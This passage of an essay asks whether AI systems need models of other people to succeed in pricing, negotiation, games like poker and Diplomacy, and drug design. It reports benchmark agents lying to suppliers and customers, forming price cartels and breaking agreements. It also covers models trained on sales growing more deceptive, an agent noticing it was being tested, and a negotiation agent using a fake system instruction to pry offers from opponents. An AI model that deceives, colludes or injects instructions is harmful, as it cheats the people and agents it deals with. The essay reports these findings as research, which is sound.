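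*Lobbying and Taxes* covers all US firms with public accounts, rather than a case chosen because the lobbying succeeded. It found that firms that spend more on lobbying in one year pay lower effective tax rates in the next. It estimates that 1% more spending lowers the rate by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. This can't hold for large increases, since 30% more lobbying would then take at least 15 points off the rate. Still, this study and the tax-break study together make it hard to believe that political knowledge is worth nothing to a large firm. But the firm can hire lobbyists instead of having that knowledge itself, just as the shopkeeper can check a forecast on a phone.

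### High prices from a small table

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether firms need to understand their rivals to collude with them, using programs with almost no understanding of the market. The programs used *Q-learning*, which stores an estimate of how good each action is in each situation and adjusts the estimate after every try. In the main experiments, two programs sold competing products. Each could choose among 15 prices and stored only the last price that each of them had charged, so it had 225 possible situations and 3,375 estimates to learn. The programs started with no formula for demand, could not communicate, and treated the rival's price as just another input.

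The researchers measured success by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi_{\text{programs}}-\pi_{\text{competitive}}}{\pi_{\text{monopoly}}-\pi_{\text{competitive}}}.$$

The programs usually ended up between 70% and 90% of the way to the profit from perfect collusion, and at 85% in a typical setting. At 85%, each crate seller would make $12.29, compared with $12.50 under perfect collusion. The percentage fell to 64% with three programs and 56% with four.

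The programs also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and over the following rounds both gradually returned to the old prices. The same threat stops colluding crate sellers from undercutting each other, and the programs learned it without any concept of loyalty, anger or competition law.

So a program can make more than the competitive profit without a model of humans, at least in this market. The table still counts as a world model, though an extremely narrow one, because it predicts how much each price will earn, including the cost of retaliation.

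The programs also relied on knowledge that was not in the table. The researchers first calculated the competitive and monopoly prices, then gave the programs a range of prices from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Learning then took about 850,000 rounds in the typical setting, which would be more than 2,300 years for a shop that changed its prices once a day. A firm could train its program in a simulation instead, but whoever built the simulation would need a model of the buyers and the rival.

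Critics have emphasized how slowly the programs learn. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the algorithm works and found no immediate reason for alarm about competition. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, changed what the programs learned from each round. Programs that learned only from the price they had charged could settle near the monopoly price. When the programs also calculated what every other price would have earned, and maximized only immediate profit, prices fell to the competitive level.

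Better knowledge of a market does not always bring more profit. The programs in the second group had a better model of the consequences of their choices but made less money, because each could predict the gain from undercutting the other. A firm might still have profited if it alone had the better model, but if every firm gets it, the customers can benefit instead.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations and inferred from changes in pricing patterns which ones had started to use pricing software. In places with two stations, margins rose by more than a quarter if both had adopted it, and didn't rise if only one had. It looks as if the software learned to avoid competition, but the researchers could see only the prices, so they couldn't tell how much the software needed to know.

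### Profit by luck

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms could look like skilled profit-maximizers without understanding anything. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an observer might praise their foresight. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic changes, although no traveller has changed route or learned anything.

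Alchian thought markets select firms in much the same way. Firms that happen to make a profit survive, and others copy them, often without knowing which habits led to the profit. An economist who knows the conditions for survival can predict which firms will last, even if the owners don't know those conditions. Alchian also doubted that "maximize profit" could guide an owner under uncertainty, because each decision leads to a range of possible profits and no range is plainly the highest.

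The argument shows that a *population* of firms can fit its market even if each firm understands very little, but it offers much less guidance on how a single firm should try to succeed. The process requires many firms to fail, and it works only if the conditions for success stay stable for long enough. A company with one shop and one chance therefore has good reason to learn about its market. Even a firm that stays in business for years can earn far less than it would under a better-informed owner.

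### What language models gain by predicting others

Language models start with much of the knowledge that the Q-learning programs lacked, and they reach high prices far sooner. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market based on the one that Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 rounds, each agent read its instructions, recent prices and profits, and its own notes from earlier rounds, and then set a price. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within that time, although their instructions never mentioned collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. For example, agents charged less when the instructions included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more.

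The high prices alone show only that the agents made money, which the Q-learning programs also did. The agents' notes are better evidence that they were predicting what a rival would do. The notes included worries about price wars, and the researchers' tests indicated that these worries helped keep prices high.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a longer test, an agent runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the location, finds suppliers online and orders from them by email. It is told that only its final bank balance counts. Some suppliers overcharge, change the terms after a deal or go out of business, and customers write to demand refunds. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that by mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at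 $15,515.

These balances measure profit, and an agent could earn a good deal without understanding people. Andon Labs found that the best agents tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and to get goods at low prices, by bargaining or finding better suppliers. The simulated buyers at the machine are fairly simple. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from a paper on the benchmark that each product has a reference price, a basic level of sales and a sensitivity to price. Selling to these buyers is closer to the crate market than to serving real customers. A model of other minds helps more with the suppliers and competitors, who answer emails.

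The agents' lies are the clearest evidence that they use such a model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier for $1.00, but the supplier refused. Opus then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched the price. The lie works only by changing what the second supplier believes, so it is hard to explain as skill at managing stock. In another run, Opus multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

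Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that several earlier Claude models also had a habit of lying to customers about having paid refunds. Opus 4.8 no longer did this, but it still fixed prices, though less often than they had.

Price-fixing happens in a version of the test where several agents run machines at the same location, each scored on its own balance and able to email the others. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a game in which all the competitors were buying drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. That lowered its margin from 65 cents to 64, so it needed less than 2% more sales to come out ahead. The crate sellers have the same incentive to undercut. But a Q-learning program can't propose an agreement it is about to break, and Sol's proposal was useful to it only if the others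 believed it.

Other agents have made longer plans. Futurism reports that in an earlier game Claude organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an agent that planned to supply a competitor until he was in "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In Andon Labs' internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

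It is much less clear whether dishonesty increases profit. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance in September 2026, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and came second with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games against competitors, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Opus 5.5 also made less money, $9,235 against $11,182, but its refusal to collude doesn't explain the difference, because both balances come from runs without competitors. The test rewards predicting how a supplier will respond, and an honest bargainer can use that prediction too.

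An agent can also know more than its rivals about its situation and still run the business worse. Fable 5.2 recognized that it was being tested. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed and a test question when a customer complained, and it doubted that its trading partners were real. 新智元 points out that some of this was right, since suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, according to the benchmark's description. Yet Fable 5.2 finished twelfth, with $9,628. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor score to caution, so the run doesn't establish that the extra knowledge did harm.

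### Training on sales

The agents in these tests could already predict people when the shop opened. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines what happens when models are trained to win customers or votes. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products and campaign messages for candidates. Another language model played an audience with many different personalities and chose between competing messages. The researchers then trained the two models on the messages that won.

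Sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. In the election task, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. This happened even though the models were told to stay truthful.

These figures show that false statements helped win the audience over. They don't show that this training gave the models a new understanding of people, because models of this size have already been trained on an enormous amount of persuasive text. More direct evidence for the "rewards" claim comes from one of the two kinds of training, in which the models learned to predict the audience's thoughts as well as to imitate the winning messages. This generally raised their scores more than imitation alone. So a better model of the audience improved the score, although the audience was a language model and real customers may be harder to please or fool.

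### When the customers are better at it

In Anthropic's office shop, by contrast, the customers had the useful model of someone else's mind. Employees worked out that Claude liked to be helpful and used that to get bargains. According to Anthropic's follow-up report from December 2025, they goaded it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to roughly $800 in its first month or so.

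A model that predicts people well should expect customers to exaggerate their need for a discount. Claude may have had this knowledge. It resumed the discounts it had promised to end, which looks more like a failure to act on a prediction than a failure to make one.

The second phase supports that reading. Anthropic gave the shop newer models, better tools and a second AI agent as chief executive. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, although the chief executive still approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made the shopkeeper look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This protects the margin from a persuasive customer without predicting anyone's behaviour, whether or not the shopkeeper sees through the persuasion, so it partly replaced what a better model of people might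 have provided.

The procedure couldn't cover everything. An employee once proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions later at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were keen until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

AI models have struggled even more in real markets, outside a friendly office. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models devise their own businesses and try to maximize profit from real customers. In early December 2026, the benchmark's page showed fifteen businesses, five each from models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes and a service called Santa Picked Up. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742. None was profitable, and the one with the smallest loss, $18, had made no sales.

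These fifteen companies are small and perhaps very young, so their losses are weak evidence of what the models will eventually earn. But although the models can discuss tax law, funerals and advertising at length, all fifteen companies have so far done worse than a program that could only leave the money in the bank.

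## Does winning a negotiation require a model of the other side?

A shop can post one price for everyone, but a negotiator needs one particular person to say yes. Suppose a seller has a trinket that is worth nothing to her, and the most the buyer would pay for it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. She names a price $p$, and the buyer takes it or leaves. The chance of a sale is $1-p$, so her average earnings are

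$$p(1-p).$$

The best price is 0.5, which earns 0.25 on average.

If the seller learns which half of the range the buyer is in, her average rises to 0.3125. She still charges a buyer in the upper half 0.5, but the sale is now certain. She charges a buyer in the lower half 0.25, which half of such buyers accept, so she earns 0.125 on average. If she knows exactly how much the buyer will pay, she can charge just under that and earn 0.5 on average, so a good enough model of the buyer doubles her earnings. She can average 0.25 while knowing nothing about this buyer, but she can't reach a target of 0.3 with any fixed price.

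Knowing which half a buyer is in helps the seller only when it is the lower half. She would have charged an upper-half buyer 0.5 anyway, but with a lower-half buyer she can drop her price and make sales she would have lost. Buyers' average gain also rises, from 0.125 to 0.156, though it falls to zero when the seller knows exactly how much each buyer would pay. A model of the other side can therefore help a negotiator make a deal better for the two sides together, which negotiation researchers call *creating* value, and take a larger share of that value, which they call *claiming* it.

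In this example the seller needs only one number, which she might overhear. Real buyers have good reason to hide that number, so she may have to work it out from what they say and do.

### Poker without reading the opponent

In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player wins, the others lose. When there are two players, such a game has an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. If $\sigma^*$ is one player's equilibrium strategy and $v$ is what it earns on average against an equilibrium opponent, then

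$$u(\sigma^*,\tau)\ge v \quad\text{for every opposing strategy } \tau.$$

An opponent can't push the strategy's average payoff below $v$ by playing differently. In a game where both players have the same options and payoffs, $v$ is zero, so no opponent can beat the strategy on average.

A simplified poker hand shows how this works. The pot holds $100. Ann has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and she may bet another $100. Her opponent, Bob, can then call or fold. Ann bets every strong hand and half of the worthless ones, so a third of her bets are bluffs. When Bob calls, he risks $100 to win $200 and wins a third of the time, so on average he gains nothing, the same as if he folds. Ann earns an average of $75 a hand whether Bob always calls, always folds or does some of each. She can calculate this strategy from the size of the pot and the bet, without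 knowing anything about Bob.

Knowing how Bob plays could still earn Ann more. If he always folds, she can bet every hand and make $100. But if he notices and starts calling every time, her earnings drop to $50. So a model of Bob helps if he is predictable, but Ann doesn't need one to secure her $75.

Poker programs found strategies of this kind by playing against themselves. In a method called *regret matching*, a program calculates after each round how much more each alternative would have earned, adds up these regrets, and plays the alternatives in proportion to their totals. In two-player zero-sum games, the program's average strategy over many rounds approaches an equilibrium. Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus used a related method to beat four leading professionals at two-player Texas hold'em in 2017, without having studied their style. Its successor Pluribus beat professionals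 at six-player tables in 2019, although the method isn't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium with more than two players. It probably worked anyway partly because poker gives players few chances to help one another and the rules forbid them to team up.

### Diplomacy, where players need help

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centers. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support, often from another player's unit. According to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), the game is designed so that no one can win without help. The game is zero-sum overall, but any two players can gain together at the expense of the other five. Games in which players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete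 are called *mixed-motive* games.

Allies have to coordinate, which Ann didn't. If one ally attacks Munich while the other supports an attack on Berlin, the support is wasted. Either plan would work if both players expected it, so a player's best order depends on what their partner usually does.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested how far self-play could get without human game records in the version of Diplomacy where players can't talk. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ legal combinations of orders, too many to compare, so a neural network in their program, DORA, proposes a shortlist. A second network estimates how good the resulting positions are, and DORA uses regret matching to look for an equilibrium among the shortlisted moves. To find moves that the first network would never propose, DORA also changes the orders of a few neighboring units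 in a good move and keeps the new move if it does better. Both networks then learn from the result.

In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA scored 78% against top human players after a correction for luck. But a program that the researchers trained specifically against DORA beat it 90.5% of the time. This was possible because DORA had only approximated an equilibrium, and only an exact equilibrium guarantees that a player won't lose on average.

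With seven players, the results were very different. SearchBot, in the table below, is an earlier program that learned from human games and added search. If all seven players were equally good, each would score 14.3%.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which run played alone |
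| A program that began from human games, then used self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |

Copies of DORA easily beat a lone outsider, but a single DORA did slightly worse than average when it was the outsider. It did better among weaker players, scoring 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, which Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained on more than 150,000 human games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). Bakhtin and colleagues think DORA had settled into an equilibrium very different from the one people play.

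The two versions had almost the same board, rules for moving units and training method, and the same objective of capturing supply centers. The main change was from one opponent to six possible partners, and self-play was no longer enough. DORA needed to know the habits of the other players, which in this case imitated people. It wasn't only missing an understanding of human psychology, because two DORAs from separate runs also did badly with each other.

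Later agents therefore used a model of human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) builds on a method that penalizes a strategy $\pi$ for straying from what people would do:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[u(\pi)]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{human}}).$$

The last term measures how far the program's choices differ from the predicted human ones. When $\lambda$ is very large, the program imitates people, and when it is zero, the program ignores the predicted human choices. With a moderate penalty, the program predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did and played much better.

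Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, added conversation. It used the board and the players' messages to predict what each player would do, planned its own moves, and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average. Its language model was tiny by today's standards, and the program could only play Diplomacy, so its model of people was good but covered very little of human life.

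### Understanding a person and feeling for them

Experiments with people separate two possible meanings of "getting inside someone's head". In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008), business students negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not reach a deal on price alone. But the seller would need a job after returning from a sailing trip, and the buyer needed managers, so a lower price plus a future job suited both.

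The researchers told some buyers to think about the seller's interests and purposes, others to imagine the seller's feelings, and the rest to focus on their own role. Pairs reached a deal 76% of the time when the buyer thought about the seller's interests, 54% when the buyer imagined the seller's feelings, and 39% when the buyer focused on their own role. The gap between 76% and 54% could be chance, but the gap between 76% and 39% is hard to explain by chance. Sellers were happiest with the buyers who had imagined their feelings.

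In another experiment, a recruiter and a job candidate bargained over eight issues. The bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, and these values were reversed for vacation time. They would each get 2,800 points from these two issues by splitting both down the middle, but 4,000 if each gave way on the issue that mattered less to them. A recruiter who doesn't know the candidate's priorities can easily miss this trade.

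Recruiters who considered the candidate's thoughts scored 6,220 points on average, and those who focused on their own role scored 5,515. Recruiters who imagined the candidate's feelings scored 5,092, which was not reliably lower than 5,515, and their candidates scored higher than the other candidates. Empathy seems to have helped the pair find a better deal but also led the recruiter to concede the gains to the candidate. These were classroom exercises with made-up points. Scientific American's *Empathy in Negotiations Can Both Help and Hinder* describes later research in which each approach was useful in some situations.

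All the students could already model other people, so the experiments measured the effect of reminding them to do so. *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) tests what happens without such a model by simulating programs that bargain over colored chips. Each program needs the chips to cross a board to a secret destination. The simplest programs learn only which offers tend to succeed. *First-order* programs also reason about what the partner wants, and *second-order* programs reason about what the partner thinks they themselves want.

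Two of the simplest programs often traded well with each other. But each could get a larger share by being slower to change its offers, and if both refused to change at all, the talks failed. A first-order program, which had a little insight into the other side, prevented this breakdown by accommodating a partner that wouldn't change its offers. This saved the deal, but the partner took most of the gains. Second-order programs usually beat first-order ones because they could choose offers based on what those offers would reveal about their own interests. Against the simplest programs, though, the extra level of reasoning added no benefit.

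A model of the other side is also more useful when the situation changes often. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022), the same researchers found that programs gained little from reasoning about others when the board and goals were the same every time, because a simple program could remember which offers worked. They gained more when the boards and goals kept changing, because an understanding of what the partner is trying to do transfers to a new board better than a memory of past offers.

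### Knowing what the other side wants, and using it

Language models usually know a lot about what people want. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps them bargain in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Models acting as buyer and seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, warranty and color. One side, both or neither received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood the lists. Each side's outcome was scored on a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is the ideal deal. Yet when only the seller had a list, the seller's score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719.

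The sellers found out what the buyers wanted and gave it to them, often without asking for anything in return. Making the models write down a concession and a demand before every offer didn't fix this. The final price depended far more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. The two models tested, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind today's best, which may not fail as badly.

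Language models may negotiate badly partly because of how developers train them. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that leading models accept deals that leave them worse off and keep negotiating when no deal could benefit both sides. It attributes this to training that rewards fluent, agreeable text. Training on bargaining can help a great deal. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a fairly small model that had practiced as a buyer earned nearly twice the reward of GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. The two models closed deals at similar rates, so the small model earned more mainly by getting better terms. This is good evidence that practice made it a better bargainer, but it could have learned to hold out for a lower price without learning anything new about sellers.

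A much narrower system can also negotiate well. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people, language models and custom-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents, which update probabilities as they see how others respond, captured the most value. They made aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. These agents do model the other players, but only how they behave in this one game.

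*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. All the agents ran on the same model, so differences in their results came from the instructions rather than from how much they knew about people. Friendly agents reached more deals, while assertive ones got more out of the deals they reached but created somewhat less value with the other side. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that an agent called The Art of the Deal, which its designer had told to be ruthless, did poorly because the others kept walking away. Before each negotiation, the overall winner worked out its priorities, its limits and what the other side might want.

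The agent that claimed the most value avoided modeling the other side. It sent a message disguised as a system instruction that asked its opponent to list three offers, from opening to final, and promised that the agent wouldn't see the answer. Opponents often complied, which gave the agent something close to the exact figure that doubles the seller's earnings in the trinket example. The trick required knowledge of how language models handle instructions rather than of what this opponent cared about, and a human buyer probably wouldn't fall for it. The other agents rated negotiating with this agent as one of the worst experiences in the competition, which would matter more if they had to deal with it again.

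### Do stronger models get better terms?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI negotiation with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained for them without further help. Four copies of the market ran at once. The one whose deals were honored produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the others, each person was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, Opus on average got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, a broken bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

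People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no reliable difference. That is surprising given how much instructions mattered in the competition, though the entrants there had refined their instructions, while the employees had given Claude an interview of under ten minutes. Opus and Haiku differ in many ways besides how well they predict people, so the price gap measures the value of a better agent overall, not just of a better model of people.

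Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that in retail price negotiations, buyers whose agents were weaker than the seller's paid about 2% more than buyers whose agents were evenly matched with the seller's. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models haggled with simulated suppliers. A model that accepted the first quote would have kept 50% of the bargaining range. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, kept 81%, and the worst, Kimi K2.6, kept 60%. The choice of model mattered about four times as much as the supplier's behavior.

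But the advantage of a stronger model depends on whom it faces. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. More capable models created more value and avoided loss-making contracts, which the weakest group accepted in 19.2% of negotiations and the strongest group never accepted. The company that made a model predicted its share of the gains better than the model's capability did. Buyers kept 40% of the gains on average when OpenAI's models bargained with copies of themselves and 70% when Alibaba's Qwen models did. Qwen's flagship, though capable, kept only 27% as a seller against other companies' models.

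None of these differences mattered as much to the split as the patience written into the instructions, which both sides could see. It accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the researchers' design produced. The figure depends partly on how widely they chose to vary patience, but theory also predicts a strong effect. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay shrinks what a deal is worth to them. If the first side's gains keep a fraction $\delta_1$ of their value after each round and the second side's keep $\delta_2$, the first side gets

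$$\frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

If both sides lose 10% of a deal's value with each round of delay, the side that offers first gets about 53% of the gains. If the other side loses 20% per round instead, the first side's share rises to 71%. Each side has to know how much the other loses from delay, but learning anything more about the other doesn't increase its own share.

So the value of a human model depends less on how narrow the goal is than on the payoff structure, meaning what each side gains or loses from every combination of choices. Suppose the trinket's buyer names the price instead, and the seller can only accept or refuse. The seller's goal is as narrow as before. But a buyer who knows that the trinket is worth nothing to the seller can offer a penny, and she does better to accept than to refuse. Knowing the most the buyer would have paid, which was worth 0.25 to her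 when she set the price, no longer helps her.

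## Where does the knowledge needed to design a drug end?

How much a drug designer needs to know depends on what counts as success. A chemist may be satisfied when a molecule binds to the right protein, but doctors want it to help patients without harming them, regulators want proof that it does, and shareholders want it to sell. Each of these objectives is narrow, but meeting them takes very different amounts of knowledge.

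| Objective | Score | What a system has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | How tightly the molecule holds on to a chosen protein | The shapes of the protein and the molecule, and the forces between them |
| Treatment | Patients' health and side effects | Where the molecule goes in the body, what else it affects, and whether blocking the protein helps |
| Approval | The regulator's decision | How a trial will turn out, and what evidence the regulator will accept |
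| Sales | Revenue | What doctors will prescribe, what insurers will pay for, and what rivals will launch |

Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is far enough along in development to illustrate all four. The disease gradually scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

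### Binding

A common measure of binding is the dissociation constant $K_d$, the concentration at which a drug occupies half the copies of its target protein. At concentration $C$, the share it occupies is

$$\frac{C}{C+K_d}.$$

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports a $K_d$ of 4.32 nanomoles per liter for the drug rentosertib and its target, the protein TNIK. At ten times that concentration, the drug occupies 91% of the protein. The formula for occupancy uses only the drug's concentration and $K_d$, so a system scored on binding can ignore the patient's lungs.

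Narrow models do well at this kind of problem. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and a designer who knows the shape can look for a pocket that a drug would fit. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, the physician Emilia Javorsky points out that AlphaFold relied heavily on the Protein Data Bank, where scientists had spent decades uploading sequences and their matching structures. A model can learn from those pairs without any information about hospitals or prices.

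Other researchers had already published X-ray structures of TNIK. Insilico's team chose the pocket where the protein binds ATP, the cell's fuel, because drugs for related proteins often work there. They set the company's Chemistry42 program to generate molecules that would form a hydrogen bond at one point in the pocket and reach into a cavity behind it. The program could stay within chemistry because people had already used biology to decide where it should search. The pricing programs in the collusion experiments had a similar advantage, since economists had already worked out a sensible range of prices for them.

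The researchers made and tested the most promising molecules, but the first ones that bound well would not have worked well as pills. In tests with liver material, they broke down quickly and interfered with enzymes that process other drugs. They also barely dissolved. A score for binding alone would not have revealed these problems. The team then improved these properties to produce rentosertib. Going from finding the target to choosing a candidate for further testing took about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

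### Treatment

New drugs usually go through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests for a benefit in patients, and Phase 3 tests whether that benefit holds in a larger group. About 90% of the candidates that enter Phase 1 never reach the market. *Why 90% of clinical drug development fails and how to improve it?* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2022) attributes 40–50% of the failures to lack of effect, 30% to toxicity, 10–15% to poor drug-like properties, such as low solubility, and 10% to poor planning or a lack of commercial need.

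Poor drug-like properties caused 30–40% of failures in the 1990s, so developers have become much better at avoiding them. Yet the overall success rate has hardly changed. *Need for NAMs*, a July 2026 review of 32 publications, finds that the failure rate in the 2000s and 2010s was about 91%, similar to the 1960s, and that biological factors accounted for about 77% of failures. Perhaps many molecules that would once have failed because the body couldn't absorb them now get further in development, then fail because blocking their target doesn't help.

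Companies with better tools may try to treat harder diseases, so a steady failure rate doesn't prove that better knowledge is useless. One critic of the review suggested that failure rates are mainly an economic equilibrium. *Six decades of evidence*, the reviewers' reply, argues that the critic's evidence doesn't establish this, but it remains possible.

The hardest thing to predict is how blocking a particular protein with a drug will affect a person. A protein may be unusually active in scarred lungs because it causes scarring or because scarring activates it. The shopkeeper with the old ice-cream records has the same problem, since the records show which things happened together but not what a new decision would cause.

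Genetics offers a partial way around this. Some people are born with a variant that makes a protein more or less active, and their health suggests what a drug with a similar effect would do, even if researchers don't understand every step between the protein and the disease. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, analyzed 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease. Pairings with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market as those without it. The advantage was usually greatest in Phases 2 and 3, where trials test whether the drug works.

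A fact from genetics can replace part of a model of the disease, just as a shop can use a rival's posted price without knowing the rival's costs. But it can't replace the whole model. Minikel and colleagues note that only two of 645 genes newly linked to type 2 diabetes since 2020 were targets of drugs already on the market.

Insilico chose TNIK with a program called PandaOmics, which ranks possible targets for a disease. The program uses tissue data from patients, maps of how genes interact, and the text of papers, trial records and grant applications. People narrowed the search to one class of proteins, and to new targets that a small molecule could reach, and TNIK ranked first. Earlier research had linked TNIK to several processes that drive scarring, but it was a new target for this disease.

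The developers had checked their method by training it on data from before a cutoff date, then seeing whether it predicted which targets the drug industry would later take up. That test rewards predicting what companies will find interesting, which overlaps with what will help patients but isn't the same. Some knowledge of how people behave can therefore improve a method's score even when the task is to find a protein.

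AI-discovered drugs have so far done better at the chemistry than at the biology. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 21 of 24 compounds succeeded in Phase 1 but only 4 of 10 in Phase 2. The website ProMarket puts the usual success rates at about half for Phase 1 and about 40% for Phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an October 2026 review that still relies on this analysis, explains that Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target benefits patients.

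With only ten drugs, the true success rate in Phase 2 could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The lead in Phase 1 may also come partly from easier projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an observation by Bender and colleagues that most AI programs work on established biology, with chemistry that is unlikely to cause safety problems. Even if the lead is real, most candidates would still fail. Suppose 10% of ordinary candidates reach the market and half pass Phase 1. If AI raises the Phase 1 rate to 87.5% and changes nothing else, 17.5% will reach the market.

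Rentosertib's early results in patients were promising. After Phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took a placebo or rentosertib on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that patients on 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 mL more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 mL less. Each group had only about 18 patients, so the difference could shrink in a larger trial. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhea and low potassium as rare side effects.

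### Approval and sales

A drug can work and still fail its trial. Suppose researchers compare a drug with a placebo and want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level. If patients' results vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, each group needs about

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

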